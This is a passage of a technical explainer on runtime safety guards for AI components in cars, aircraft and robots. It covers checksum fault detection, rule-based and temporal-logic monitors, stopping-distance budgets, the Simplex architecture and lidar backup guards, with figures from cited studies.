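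The check can miss errors even when the arithmetic is exact. If one entry in a column is 4 too high and another is 4 too low, the plain column sum stays the same. If a weight changes in memory before the software calculates either checksum, both use the wrong weight and match. Weights aren't supposed to change while the car is driving, so engineers can calculate their sums in advance and store them separately. A later change then causes a mismatch.

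In theory, the method adds very little computation. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, and one column check adds 17 million more and some additions, or less than 0.1 per cent. But Gao and colleagues measured an average overhead of 11.98 per cent on Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip. The measured overhead is probably higher because the extra steps have to fetch data and run on parts of the chip that are slower than its multiplication circuits.

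### Why rounding forces a tolerance

Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. The two checksum calculations add numbers in different orders, so they can disagree even on a healthy chip. The detector therefore has to ignore differences below some tolerance, and it misses any fault that causes a smaller difference.

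The classical tolerance is K × u, where K is the number of products that make up each entry and u is the relative size of a rounding error. The theory behind it requires K × u to be at most 0.01. For K = 4,096, Khosla gives about 0.0005 in the usual 32-bit format, which is within that limit, but about 32 in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit format common in AI, so the rule no longer gives a usable tolerance there.

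Khosla measured the rounding differences instead. A Tesla T4 did 20,000 fault-free multiplications of random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, which gave about 80 million row comparisons. Khosla fitted a statistical curve to the largest differences and chose a tolerance that should cause one false alarm in a million multiplications. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the 20,000 multiplications, and it applies only to the tested chip and kind of matrix.

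Gao and colleagues calculate a tolerance from the matrices themselves. They need to know how widely the numbers in each row vary, and to save time they use an upper limit on the variance:

variance ≤ (largest value − mean) × (mean − smallest value)

A program can find all three values in one pass. The resulting tolerance is safe but loose: for bfloat16, it was 48 to 158 times the actual rounding difference. Many chips add up the products in 32-bit format and round only the final result to 16 bits. A check before that rounding can use a tolerance about 1,000 times tighter, but engineers then have to change the multiplication program, which is difficult if the chip maker supplies it without source code.

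### What fault-injection experiments found

Researchers measure coverage by deliberately introducing faults and counting how many the check catches. Khosla flipped bits only in the finished product matrix. A bfloat16 number has one sign bit, eight *exponent* bits that set its scale, and seven *fraction* bits that hold its digits. The table gives the results for single flips, with 200 trials per row.

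| Flipped bit | Effect on the number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Upper exponent | Changes it by a factor of at least 65,536 | 83% |
| Lower exponent | Changes it by a factor of 2 to 256 | 69% |
| Sign | Turns plus into minus, or the reverse | 78% |
| Upper fraction | Changes it by about 3 to 49% | 5% |
| Lower fraction | Changes it by about 0.4 to 3% | 0% |

Before collecting data, Khosla set a target of catching 90 per cent of exponent flips, but the check caught 304 of 400, or 76 per cent. It missed all 600 trials that flipped lower fraction bits, even though each trial flipped two or four at once.

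The check can miss a number that has changed by a factor of 65,536 if the number shrank. Growth by that factor would throw the sum far off, but a number that shrinks almost to zero changes the sum only by about its original value. A rough calculation from Khosla's settings puts a typical entry at about 21 and the tolerance at about 13, so nearly half of the entries could shrink almost to zero without raising an alarm.

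Gao and colleagues obtained better results for large errors. They also used bfloat16 and flipped single exponent bits, in smaller matrices. Their check caught every flip in the top four exponent bits, more than 99 per cent in the next one, and between 0 and 20 per cent in the lowest, where a flip doubles or halves the number. They flipped bits in both directions but don't report the results for each direction separately, so it is unclear why the check missed none of the large errors. In 4,096 × 4,096 matrices the check was less sensitive, and for one type of data it missed every flip that changed a number by a factor of 16.

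A simple programming mistake can make a detector miss the largest errors. Some of Khosla's exponent flips made the difference between the checksums infinite or undefined, and the first version of the analysis counted these cases as undetected, which understated coverage by up to 14 percentage points in some tests. A detector should treat an infinite or undefined difference as an alarm.

False alarms are a problem because a network does so many multiplications. A network that does 100 per frame at 30 frames a second does 3,000 a second, so even Khosla's false alarm rate of one in a million would mean a false alarm about every five and a half minutes. Gao and colleagues had no false alarms in 100,000 trials of each configuration. That makes a rate above 3 in 100,000 unlikely, but a rate of 3 in 100,000 would still mean a false alarm about every 11 seconds. Their loose tolerance suggests that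 the true rate is much lower.

A single mismatch should therefore not trigger the brakes. The software can first repeat the multiplication. If the result changes, one of the two calculations was corrupted, and a third can show which one. If the result stays the same, the cause is either harmless rounding or a permanent defect, and repeating the multiplication on a second chip can help tell them apart.

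Tests on faulty hardware are less encouraging than tests with injected faults. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) applied checksums to one of the matrix multiplications in a language model while it trained on data-centre machines known to corrupt data. The test used the 32-bit format because the check raised false alarms on healthy machines at bfloat16. The check flagged errors frequently on one of the 15 faulty machines and flagged few or none on the others. The errors it missed may have been too small to detect or may have occurred outside matrix multiplication. The check also slows the chip down, and the lighter load may lead to fewer errors. These machines had already passed the manufacturer's tests, which probably removed the chips with the most obvious defects. This result deserves more weight than the coverage figures from injected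 faults, because nobody knows how closely random bit flips resemble real defects.

The small errors that checksums miss were mostly harmless in one study of language models. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) flipped single bits in the calculations or stored weights of three models, and average accuracy across 13 tasks fell by no more than about 5 percentage points. In float16, another 16-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit cut one model's score on a set of yes-or-no questions from 84 to 63 per cent, while flips elsewhere left it at 80 per cent or more. But a small error can still push a borderline pedestrian's score below the limit, even when average accuracy stays high.

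The choice of number format can help with both problems. *Not All Errors Are Equal* found that models using whole-number arithmetic recovered best from bit flips and those using bfloat16 recovered worst. Whole-number multiplication also needs no rounding, so the checksums match exactly and the detector needs no tolerance, as Khosla notes. Vehicle networks often use whole numbers because they are faster. Checksums therefore suit a braking network converted to whole numbers better than the bfloat16 results suggest, though they still don't cover the steps between multiplications.

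### Correct execution of a wrong answer

Every check described here would have passed when glare made the network in Yang and Wang's simulation miss a pedestrian. The programs ran on time, the frames were new and undamaged, and the network would have given the right output for the stored test picture. A second run would have missed the pedestrian too, and the checksums would have matched, because the chip did the network's arithmetic correctly.

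The same applies to faulty logic in application code. Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's history as its developers had programmed it to, so these checks would have found nothing wrong. To catch such errors, a detector has to judge the output itself, for example by checking whether the car can still stop before the nearest obstacle.

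## How can a detector catch an unsafe output in time?

Many unsafe outputs break a rule that engineers can write down in advance, and a small conventional program can check that rule on every frame. For example, it can reject an output that puts a pedestrian's speed at 200 kilometres an hour without needing a second neural network. To prevent harm, the program must also detect the violation while the car can still stop.

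### Rules that need no AI

A *range limit* rejects impossible or forbidden values, such as an impossible walking speed. A *rate limit* restricts how fast a value may change. If a car travels at 20 metres a second and its camera takes 30 pictures a second, a stationary obstacle should come about 0.67 metres closer with each frame, so a sudden drop of 5 metres means a distance estimate is wrong. *Physical plausibility* rules compare several values. For example, a pedestrian who seems to be 40 metres away and four metres tall is probably much closer. *Consistency* rules compare outputs over time. For example, a person 15 metres ahead in one frame cannot have vanished by the next.

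*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) presents such rules for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft in a flight simulator. The network uses images from cameras on the wings to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centre line and how many degrees its heading is off.

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | While taxiing, the aircraft moves forward at less than 5 metres a second |
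| Tolerated glitch | The heading error may leave the range of −10 to 10 degrees for less than 2 seconds |
| Limit on glitches | No more than three glitches occur in 20 seconds |
| Persistence | An alarm sounds if a heading error above 10 degrees lasts for more than 10 seconds |
| Progress | The aircraft nears the end of the runway within four to five minutes |
| Oscillation | The steering does not swing regularly from side to side |

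If the aircraft breaks an important rule, a switch disconnects the network. The fallback can estimate the position from speed and direction, or stop the aircraft and call a remote operator.

The limits are hard to choose. He et al. started simulated runs from many positions and headings and recorded how far the aircraft strayed from the centre line. Almost no run stayed within 30 feet, about half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within 50 feet. A guard with a 30-foot limit would have intervened in nearly every run, but a much looser limit could let the aircraft leave the runway.

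Rules can also cover the conditions in which a network works. One network that used images from an aircraft's camera performed satisfactorily only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., because its developers had trained it on bright pictures and the aircraft's shadow caused errors in the afternoon. Dirt on the lens was harmless in most parts of the image but risky near the horizon or the front wheel. The rules therefore include a check that compares the dirt's position with a map of the sensitive areas, so that a harmless spot does not shut the network down. The paper describes these rules in detail but does not report how many failures they caught.

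All such rules miss wrong values that look plausible. If the network reports a heading error of 2 degrees when the true error is 7, the value is in range and may change smoothly, so it passes.

### Writing rules in temporal logic

"The network must detect nearby pedestrians reliably" is too vague for a program to check. *Signal temporal logic* is a notation for exact rules about values that change over time. Yang and Wang give this example:

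G( (distance < 30 m and object is a pedestrian) → F[0, 0.1 s] (confidence > 0.8) )

G means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and F means "at some moment within the stated time". The formula therefore requires that whenever a pedestrian is within 30 metres, the network's confidence exceeds 0.8 at some point in the next tenth of a second. Software can turn the formula into a monitoring program, which avoids mistakes in translating it by hand.

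The program can also calculate the margin by which the network met or broke the rule. If confidence peaked at 0.82, the margin is 0.02, and a cautious design might already slow the car down. If it peaked at 0.75, the margin is −0.05 and the rule is broken. But the program can't report the violation until the tenth of a second is over, because confidence might still rise.

Another kind of rule requires a value to be good for a certain share of the time. Suppose confidence must be above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of the last 30 frames. The program stores 30 results and counts the bad ones. Three are acceptable and the fourth raises the alarm, so if the network suddenly loses a pedestrian, the alarm comes about 133 milliseconds after the last good frame. Lowering the requirement to 80 per cent would prevent some false alarms, but the alarm would come only at the seventh bad frame, after 233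 milliseconds. A car moving at 20 metres a second would travel 2 metres further before the alarm.

### The time budget

The distance a car needs to stop after a failure is:

d = v(t_detect + t_react) + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t_detect is the time from the failure to the alarm, t_react is the time from the alarm to full braking, and a is the deceleration. A car moving at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), with a total delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, travels 10 metres before it brakes and 33 metres while braking, about 43 metres in all. Each further half-second of delay adds 10 metres.

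| Speed | 0.5 s delay | 1.0 s delay | 1.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 13 m | 18 m | 23 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 43 m | 53 m | 63 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 90 m | 105 m | 120 m |

A small overrun can be deadly. If the pedestrian is 43 metres away and the delay is 1.0 seconds instead of 0.5, the car hits the pedestrian at about 11 metres a second, or 39 kilometres an hour.

Detection time includes the wait for the next check, the time the rule needs to confirm a failure, and the computation time. He and colleagues typically run their monitoring program once or ten times a second. At one check a second, a failure that occurs just after a check goes unnoticed for almost a second, while the car travels 20 metres. A taxiing aircraft can tolerate more delay because it is slow, but at 5 metres a second and 10 degrees off course, it still moves almost 9 metres sideways in the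 10 seconds that the persistence rule allows.

Engineers can work the formula backwards to calculate the highest speed at which the detector still helps, given how far away it can recognise a problem and how hard the car can brake on a wet road.

### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex* design builds this calculation into the rule for switching to the fallback. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a program that sorts lists. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a checker goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always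 correct however bad the fast program is.

A steering or braking command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often no quick test can show that it is right. Sha's solution is to accept a command if a simple, proven controller could still recover from the state it leads to, and to reject it otherwise. The network can therefore still drive badly, but only in ways that the simple controller can recover from.

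Simplex has three parts. The *unverified controller* performs the task in normal operation and can be an AI component. The *safety controller* is the verified fallback. The *decision module* is the guard that chooses between them, and engineers must verify it too.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as *admissible* if it satisfies all safety constraints, and as *recoverable* if the safety controller can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. A car heading for a wall 5 metres away at 20 metres a second is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the car can't stop in time. The decision module has to switch to the safety controller before the system leaves the recoverable region, because by the time it leaves the admissible region, the car has already crashed.

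Suppose the safety controller is a radar-based brake that takes 0.3 seconds to build up pressure and then slows the car at 6 metres per second squared. With a stationary obstacle ahead, a state is recoverable if:

distance ≥ 0.3v + v² / 12

At 20 metres a second, that is 39.3 metres. The decision module runs every 0.1 seconds and predicts the state at its next run. The car is now 42 metres from the obstacle. If the network commands a constant speed, the car will be 40 metres away at the next run, which is enough room to stop, so the decision module allows the command. If the network commands an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the car will again be about 40 metres away but travelling at 20.3 metres a second. It would then need 40.4 metres to stop, so the decision module switches to the radar brake at once.

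A simpler switching rule is based on the worst possible command, whatever the network proposes. It shrinks the recoverable region by the largest change possible in one step and switches as soon as the system leaves this smaller region. In the example, the limit at 20 metres a second would be about 42.4 metres, so the brake would act at 42 metres even if the network's command was to hold speed. This rule takes less computation but restricts the network more.

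### Finding the recoverable region

The braking example needs only two variables and a formula from school physics. An aircraft or a robot has many more variables, so engineers have to calculate a region that they can prove safe. A classic method uses a *Lyapunov function*, which gives every state a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If engineers can prove that the number always falls while the safety controller is in charge, a system that starts below a given value stays below it. They then choose a value below which every state is admissible. Yang, Islam and colleagues use related proofs in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes of mode.

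The decision module switches dangerously late if the estimated region is too large, and interrupts the network needlessly, though safely, if it is too small. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tried to reduce these interruptions. They calculated regions for many different conditions in advance, so that a wheeled robot could assemble the right region for its current situation while driving. It could also choose between several safety controllers. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the robot's control period. The design kept the system safe under injected faults and also protected a physical robot with a machine-learning controller.

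One alternative to switching is a *safety filter*, which changes each unsafe command as little as possible. Jäger and colleagues warn that it can turn on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe region, which wears out the motors and brakes. Another is *blending*, which mixes both controllers' commands and gradually shifts the weight towards the safe one. The mixture can be worse than either command, as when one controller steers left around a tree, the other steers right, and the average command sends the vehicle into the tree.

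### What the Simplex guarantee depends on

Sha lists three properties engineers must verify. Faults in the unverified software must not corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, the simple controller must run on time, and it must work correctly despite every fault the engineers assume is possible. Partitioning or a separate chip can provide the first two. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and decision module run in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the network, an operating system crash breaks the guarantee.

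Physical damage can also invalidate the region. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha explain that a physical failure may change how the system responds, so that the original design no longer works. If worn brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second squared instead of 6, braking from 20 metres a second takes 50 metres instead of 33. A decision module that still assumes the higher figure would switch about 17 metres too late, even if its software and the radar work perfectly. The assumed deceleration has to be low enough for worn brakes and wet roads, or the system has to measure the grip and update the region.

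### Handing control back

Suppose the decision module returns control to the network as soon as the car is back in the recoverable region. The radar brake slows the car slightly, the network accelerates towards the same obstacle, and the brake acts again. The cycle repeats, and the car moves forward in jerks. In some systems, rapid switching between controllers can cause instability even if each controller is stable on its own.

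*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) solves this with a minimum *dwell time*, which gives the system the time it needs to settle under the safety controller before the unverified controller may take over again. Engineers can also set a stricter limit for handing back control than for taking over. In the braking example, the radar brake might take over when the car has less than 39.3 metres left at 20 metres a second, but keep control until the car has stopped or the road is clear.

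The car can stay settled for the full dwell time even if the network hasn't recovered. If the camera driver is still delivering old frames, the network will make the same mistake again. A careful design therefore also requires fresh data and a passed self-test before it reconnects the network, and it keeps the network disconnected if the guard has intervened several times. A limit like the one on glitches in the taxiing system would work here too.

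### An aircraft inside a geofence

Bloomfield and Rushby describe an unmanned aircraft that is an almost ideal case for a guard. The aircraft is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace called a *geofence*. Regardless of the AI component's goal, the guard needs only a map of the geofence and the aircraft's position and velocity, which conventional navigation can supply.

The guard has to act well before the aircraft reaches the fence. An aircraft flying at 30 metres a second and banking at 30 degrees has a turning radius of about 159 metres. If it heads straight for the fence, it needs that distance to turn parallel to it. A one-second delay adds 30 metres, and a navigation error of 10 metres brings the total to about 200. The turn takes around eight seconds, so a wind of 10 metres a second towards the fence adds roughly another 90 metres. The guard must then intervene about 290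 metres before the fence, which might leave the AI component little room to fly in a small block of airspace.

Bloomfield and Rushby present this as a design example and give no test results. The guard also covers only one hazard. It doesn't protect against a second aircraft in the same airspace, so someone has to keep other traffic out. If the guard and the AI component use the same satellite receiver, a position error affects both.

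Engineers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track instead of a public road. The bus then needs no sophisticated AI to perceive its surroundings, though the operator has to build the track.

### A battery-charge estimator

An electric car must know how full its battery is, partly to avoid overcharging it. If the estimate is too low, charging may continue for too long, and the battery can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. In the worst case, it can go into *thermal runaway*, a self-reinforcing rise in temperature. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) studies a neural network that estimates the charge from voltage, current and temperature. The paper proposes a conventional monitor that checks voltage and temperature and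 can block the network's estimate before the battery reaches thermal runaway.

This works without knowing the true charge because the monitor watches quantities closely connected to the danger. The team says that unless the monitor can intervene in every failure mode of the AI component, the AI component keeps some of the safety requirements. Their own monitor handles only some failures. If the charge estimate is 10 percentage points too high, voltage and temperature may stay within their limits, so the monitor doesn't intervene and the car runs out of power on a motorway. The team therefore made the AI component responsible for several problems, including some kinds of stuck or drifting output.

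Skoglund and colleagues forced single bits of the network's inputs to stay at 0 or 1 and compared the resulting estimates with those from undamaged data. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors in the estimates and faults in the temperature the smallest, although some of the temperature readings were further from their correct values. One stuck bit in the voltage had a significant effect only when the battery was below about 44 per cent charge, so a test with a full battery would have missed it.

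The results show how easily a bad input can cause a wrong output from the network, but not whether the monitor would catch it, because the team left testing the monitor for later. The training data also covered only discharging, although overcharging is the main danger. A stuck voltage reading is a particular concern because, if the monitor uses the same faulty sensor, it will receive a normal value while the battery overcharges, leaving only the temperature check. Giving the monitor a separate voltage sensor would remove this common cause of failure.

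### FAME, a monitor for pedestrian detection

Yang and Wang tested a monitor built with FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), their framework for turning temporal-logic rules into small programs that check an AI component's inputs and outputs. The monitor for their simulated pedestrian detector used less than 0.1 per cent of the processor time that the detector's network needed.

The network's confidence in nearby pedestrians fell below the required 0.8 too often in 31 of the 100 difficult scenarios, and FAME flagged 29 of these, or 93.5 per cent. With only 31 cases, the true detection rate for such scenarios could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 99 per cent. FAME raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6 per cent of runs. If each run represented a minute of driving, that rate would mean a false alarm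 about every 28 minutes. Yang and Wang give no false-alarm figure for the difficult scenarios, where a guard is more likely to make mistakes.

The detection rate is less impressive than it looks because Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure when the network broke the same rule that FAME checks. The test mainly shows that the program can usually spot a violation from the network's own output. In one successful detection, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian on the pavement, and the network's confidence fell to 0.6 for three frames before recovering. The drop broke the rule, but if the car had braked hard in response, a passenger would probably have considered it a false alarm.

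In both missed cases, the network had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule did not apply because it covers only objects that the network labels as pedestrians. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that forbids the label "statue" for anything that is truly a pedestrian. A simulator has the true labels needed to check this rule, but a car on the road would first have to identify the pedestrian correctly, which the network has just failed to do. The same gap affects a pedestrian the network never detects. FAME caught the pedestrian who disappeared in the glare because the network had already been tracking that person.

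The test also did not show that an alarm would prevent a collision, because Yang and Wang report no braking or other manoeuvre. With a total delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car that gets the alarm 30 metres from the pedestrian can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 58 kilometres an hour or less. If the alarm comes at 20 metres, the limit is about 46 kilometres an hour.

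### When the guard misses a whole kind of failure

The two statues were systematic misses. A guard with no rule for wrongly labelled pedestrians will miss every one that leaves no other trace, however often it checks, whereas one that randomly overlooks 6 per cent of failures may catch the next failure of the same kind.

Suppose an AI component fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours. The guard can recognise 90 per cent of these failures by their type, and catches 99.9 per cent of those. The rate of failures that get through is:

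10⁻³ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

Nearly all of the remaining failure rate comes from the 10 per cent of failures that the guard can't recognise. Making the guard catch every failure it can recognise would lower the rate by less than 1 per cent. To reach 10⁻⁷, the unrecognised failures would have to become 1,000 times rarer, and the evidence for that would have to come from the AI component. This is what Skoglund and colleagues mean by shared responsibility, and it brings back the testing problem that the guard was supposed to avoid.

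Driving involves many kinds of danger. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents with human drivers into 37 categories, and a guard that only brakes for obstacles ahead addresses just some of them. Robotaxis in San Francisco have also obstructed emergency crews without hitting anyone, which a collision guard would not detect. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention the counterargument that a last-second guard may not need information about how a danger arose, because it has only a few possible responses, mainly braking and swerving. That makes it simpler to choose a response, but the guard still has to detect the danger, and on a public road this usually requires its own view of the surroundings.

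### Systems with no safe state

Most of these designs assume the fallback can bring the system to rest. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that use AI, points out that no response is safe in every situation. Stopping can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with someone. A walking robot with one foot in the air has to finish its step before it can stand still, and a robot helping a patient out of bed should lower the patient before letting go.

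An aircraft in flight cannot stop either, so its fallback has to keep it flying. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that prevents fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a predefined manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up, and the pilot can continue once the aircraft is out of immediate danger. The Boeing 777 needs a fallback that lasts longer. Sha describes its two sets of flight control software, a sophisticated one written for the 777 and a simpler one that Boeing based on the 747, whose methods had been in use for over 25 years. The sophisticated software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the simpler one can handle.

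A fallback that has to keep working is much harder to build than one that switches something off. It needs power, sensors and working controls for as long as the danger lasts, and a second failure in that time can be fatal. The recoverable region also depends on how much remains of anything the fallback uses up. A drone with four minutes of battery and a five-minute flight to the nearest landing site is already outside that region, even if nothing is broken.

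Even when a person will take over, a fallback has to drive the car safely until they are ready. If a driver needs 10 seconds to look up and understand the situation, a car moving at 20 metres a second travels 200 metres in that time. The car should not enter a stretch of road where the fallback might have to cover that distance but can't do so safely.

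## How can AI perception be checked independently?

A guard that takes its list of obstacles from the network cannot detect anyone the network has missed, so it needs information about the road from another source.

In some settings, a guard can easily get its own sensor data. A laser scanner on a factory robot measures the distance to the nearest object, and a small program compares that with the robot's braking distance. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) use this example in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, and warn that in more complex settings, rules based on raw sensor readings can be too conservative or impossible to apply. For example, a car that stopped for every solid object near its path would stop too often to be practical in a city.

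### Eight designs for a guarded system

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight ways of combining AI perception, AI driving and guards. They count a design as assured only if its last line of defence is a *backup guard*, a conventionally built and verified component that uses no machine learning, even to perceive the road.

| Where the guard gets its picture | Design | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | AI perception feeds AI driving | Unassured |
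| The AI component | A guard checks driving commands against the AI component's own picture | Not assurable |
| Other AI perception | A second AI system gives the guard a separate picture | Not assurable |
| Other AI perception | Two different AI systems build one picture, which the guard also uses | Weakly assured |
| Conventional sensing | A backup guard can override the AI component | Assured |
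| Conventional sensing and the AI component | A backup guard, plus a command guard that uses the AI component's picture | Assured |
| Conventional sensing and other AI perception | A backup guard, plus a command guard that uses the jointly built picture | Assured |
| Conventional sensing and other AI perception | The same, with several backup guards for different conditions | Assured |

A guard that relies on the AI component's picture of its surroundings may be fully verified, but nobody can guarantee that the picture is accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the Safety Force Field, two published sets of rules for keeping a car out of dangerous situations. Giving the guard a second AI-generated picture leaves the same weakness unless something compares the two. Combining the outputs of two different AI systems into one picture is a little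 better because each system can make up for some of the other's mistakes.

The "assured" verdict covers only the hazards that the backup guard can perceive and handle. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a road vehicle's backup guard needs careful justification, because software without machine learning can perceive a street only crudely.

The weaker guards are there so that the backup intervenes less often. Nuclear power stations work in a similar way. A control system runs the plant, a second system steps in to keep it within safe limits, and a shutdown system guarantees that it stops if it exceeds those limits. An emergency shutdown is disruptive and expensive, so the second system is worth having even though the final guarantee doesn't depend on it.

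In a car, the network might identify an object ahead as a cardboard box and plan to drive over it. A conventional backup guard would detect only an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. A command guard with its own AI perception might also detect only an obstruction, but early enough to change lanes.

### Diverse perception

A second perception system can use different sensors, a different kind of network or different training images. It can also do a simpler job. The main system has to predict where people will go, so it has to distinguish cyclists from pedestrians, and perhaps detect where each person is looking. The guard's system could detect objects without classifying them and draw a safety margin around each. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that the simpler system's output would be more trustworthy, but say that this is hard to prove. They have little doubt that combinations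 of different systems are generally more reliable than single ones. Engineers still can't easily show how much more reliable a particular pair is.

The two systems will sometimes disagree. Suppose each reports an obstacle that isn't there once in 10 hours, at different times. A car that brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle will brake unnecessarily once every five hours. If the car brakes only when both agree, most of these false alarms disappear, but it won't brake for a pedestrian that either system misses. The car can instead merge the two systems' outputs into one picture of its surroundings, but the merging software can add faults of its own, as in the Uber crash.

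Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a method that resembles a theory of human perception. The system keeps one picture of the road, predicts what each sensor should report next, and adjusts the picture when the predictions are slightly wrong. A large error counts as a "surprise" and triggers a slower reasoning program to look for an explanation. For example, a car that the system has tracked for some time might suddenly vanish. One possible explanation is that an undetected vehicle, such as a white truck against clouds, is now hiding it. The program could add that vehicle to the picture and change lanes as a precaution. A Tesla crash in Taiwan in 2020 inspired the example. The method would not help on an empty road, where the truck hides nothing that the system was tracking. Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence for this design and still add a conventional backup guard.

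### Guards for narrow conditions

A backup guard that has to work everywhere will be crude, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several guards, each for a *micro-ODD*, a very narrow operational design domain. In dense traffic, a forward-looking radar could trigger the emergency brake. On a motorway, cameras with conventional image processing could look further ahead, and the guard could reduce speed instead of braking hard. Each guard should raise fewer false alarms and intervene less abruptly than one built for all roads.

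Another detector has to recognise the current conditions and select the guard, and engineers have to assure this detector too. Bloomfield and Rushby think its task may be simple enough for conventional software. But if a car leaves the motorway and joins a queue while the motorway guard is still active, that guard may be unsuited to a stopped car 20 metres ahead. Running both guards during a transition would be safer but would cause more false alarms.

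### A lidar check without machine learning

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extends the Simplex idea from control to perception. The AI component drives, and a conventional guard built around lidar looks for obstacles that the AI has missed.

The guard can be simple because avoiding a collision takes less information than driving. It does not need to identify an obstacle or measure its height, except to determine whether the car fits underneath. It can ignore anything completely hidden behind another obstacle, since the car would hit the nearer one first. It can safely underestimate distances, but engineers have to limit how much it overestimates them, because that is dangerous.

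The guard uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. A rotating lidar has a stack of lasers, each tilted at a fixed angle. For each direction, the algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which should hit the road, and works upwards. It calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next. On a flat road the slope is close to 0 degrees, and on the back of a car it is close to 90. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair of points to the next, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

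In an idealised case with a flat road, a vertical surface and exact measurements, the program provably detects any obstacle that two neighbouring beams hit. The line between the two points they hit has a slope of 90 degrees. The line from the last point on the road to the lower of the two has some slope α between 0 and 90 degrees. The slope therefore changes by α and then by 90 − α. These changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 degrees or more, far above the threshold.

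The beams spread apart with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller for two beams to hit it. Bansal and colleagues extend the analysis to sloping surfaces, raised obstacles, hills and measurement errors. They summarise the height limit as a straight line:

y ≥ kx + b

Here y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and k and b depend on the lidar and the program's settings. With invented values of k = 0.03 and b = 0.1 metres, the program is certain to detect an obstacle 0.75 metres tall out to about 21.7 metres. It may detect the same obstacle further away, but this is not guaranteed. For a neural network, nobody can name a height and distance at which it is certain to detect a person.

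When the program detects an obstacle that is missing from the AI component's list, the guard calculates whether the car could hit the obstacle before stopping. If it could, the guard applies the brakes.

### The speed limit

A guaranteed detection distance D sets a maximum safe speed v. For a delay L and a deceleration a, the stopping-distance formula gives:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Bansal and colleagues apply this to an obstacle 0.75 metres tall, about the height of a saloon car's rear, excluding ground clearance. With a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit is 17.71 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour. That corresponds to a guaranteed detection distance of only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres.

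The delay looks too short. The longest processing times measured for the guard's two parts add up to 0.048 seconds, which lowers the limit to about 17.4 metres a second. If the lidar turns ten times a second, waiting for the next scan can add another tenth of a second, and the limit drops to about 16.7. Grip matters more. On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 metres per second squared, the limit is about 13 metres a second, or 47 kilometres an hour. A better lidar would raise the limit. With the lidar on Waymo's cars, which has 64 lasers instead of the simulated 32, the program can detect anything taller than half a metre throughout the 75-metre range, according to the calculations. That would allow about 33 metres a second on a dry road.

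Bansal and colleagues tested the design in 2,400 simulated approaches to a stationary vehicle, at speeds from 5 to 40 metres per second. They deleted the vehicle from the AI component's output to imitate a missed detection. Below the speed limit, the guarded car did as well as one that braked immediately, colliding only when the starting distance was too short for any system to avoid a crash. Above the limit, it collided more often than the car that braked immediately.

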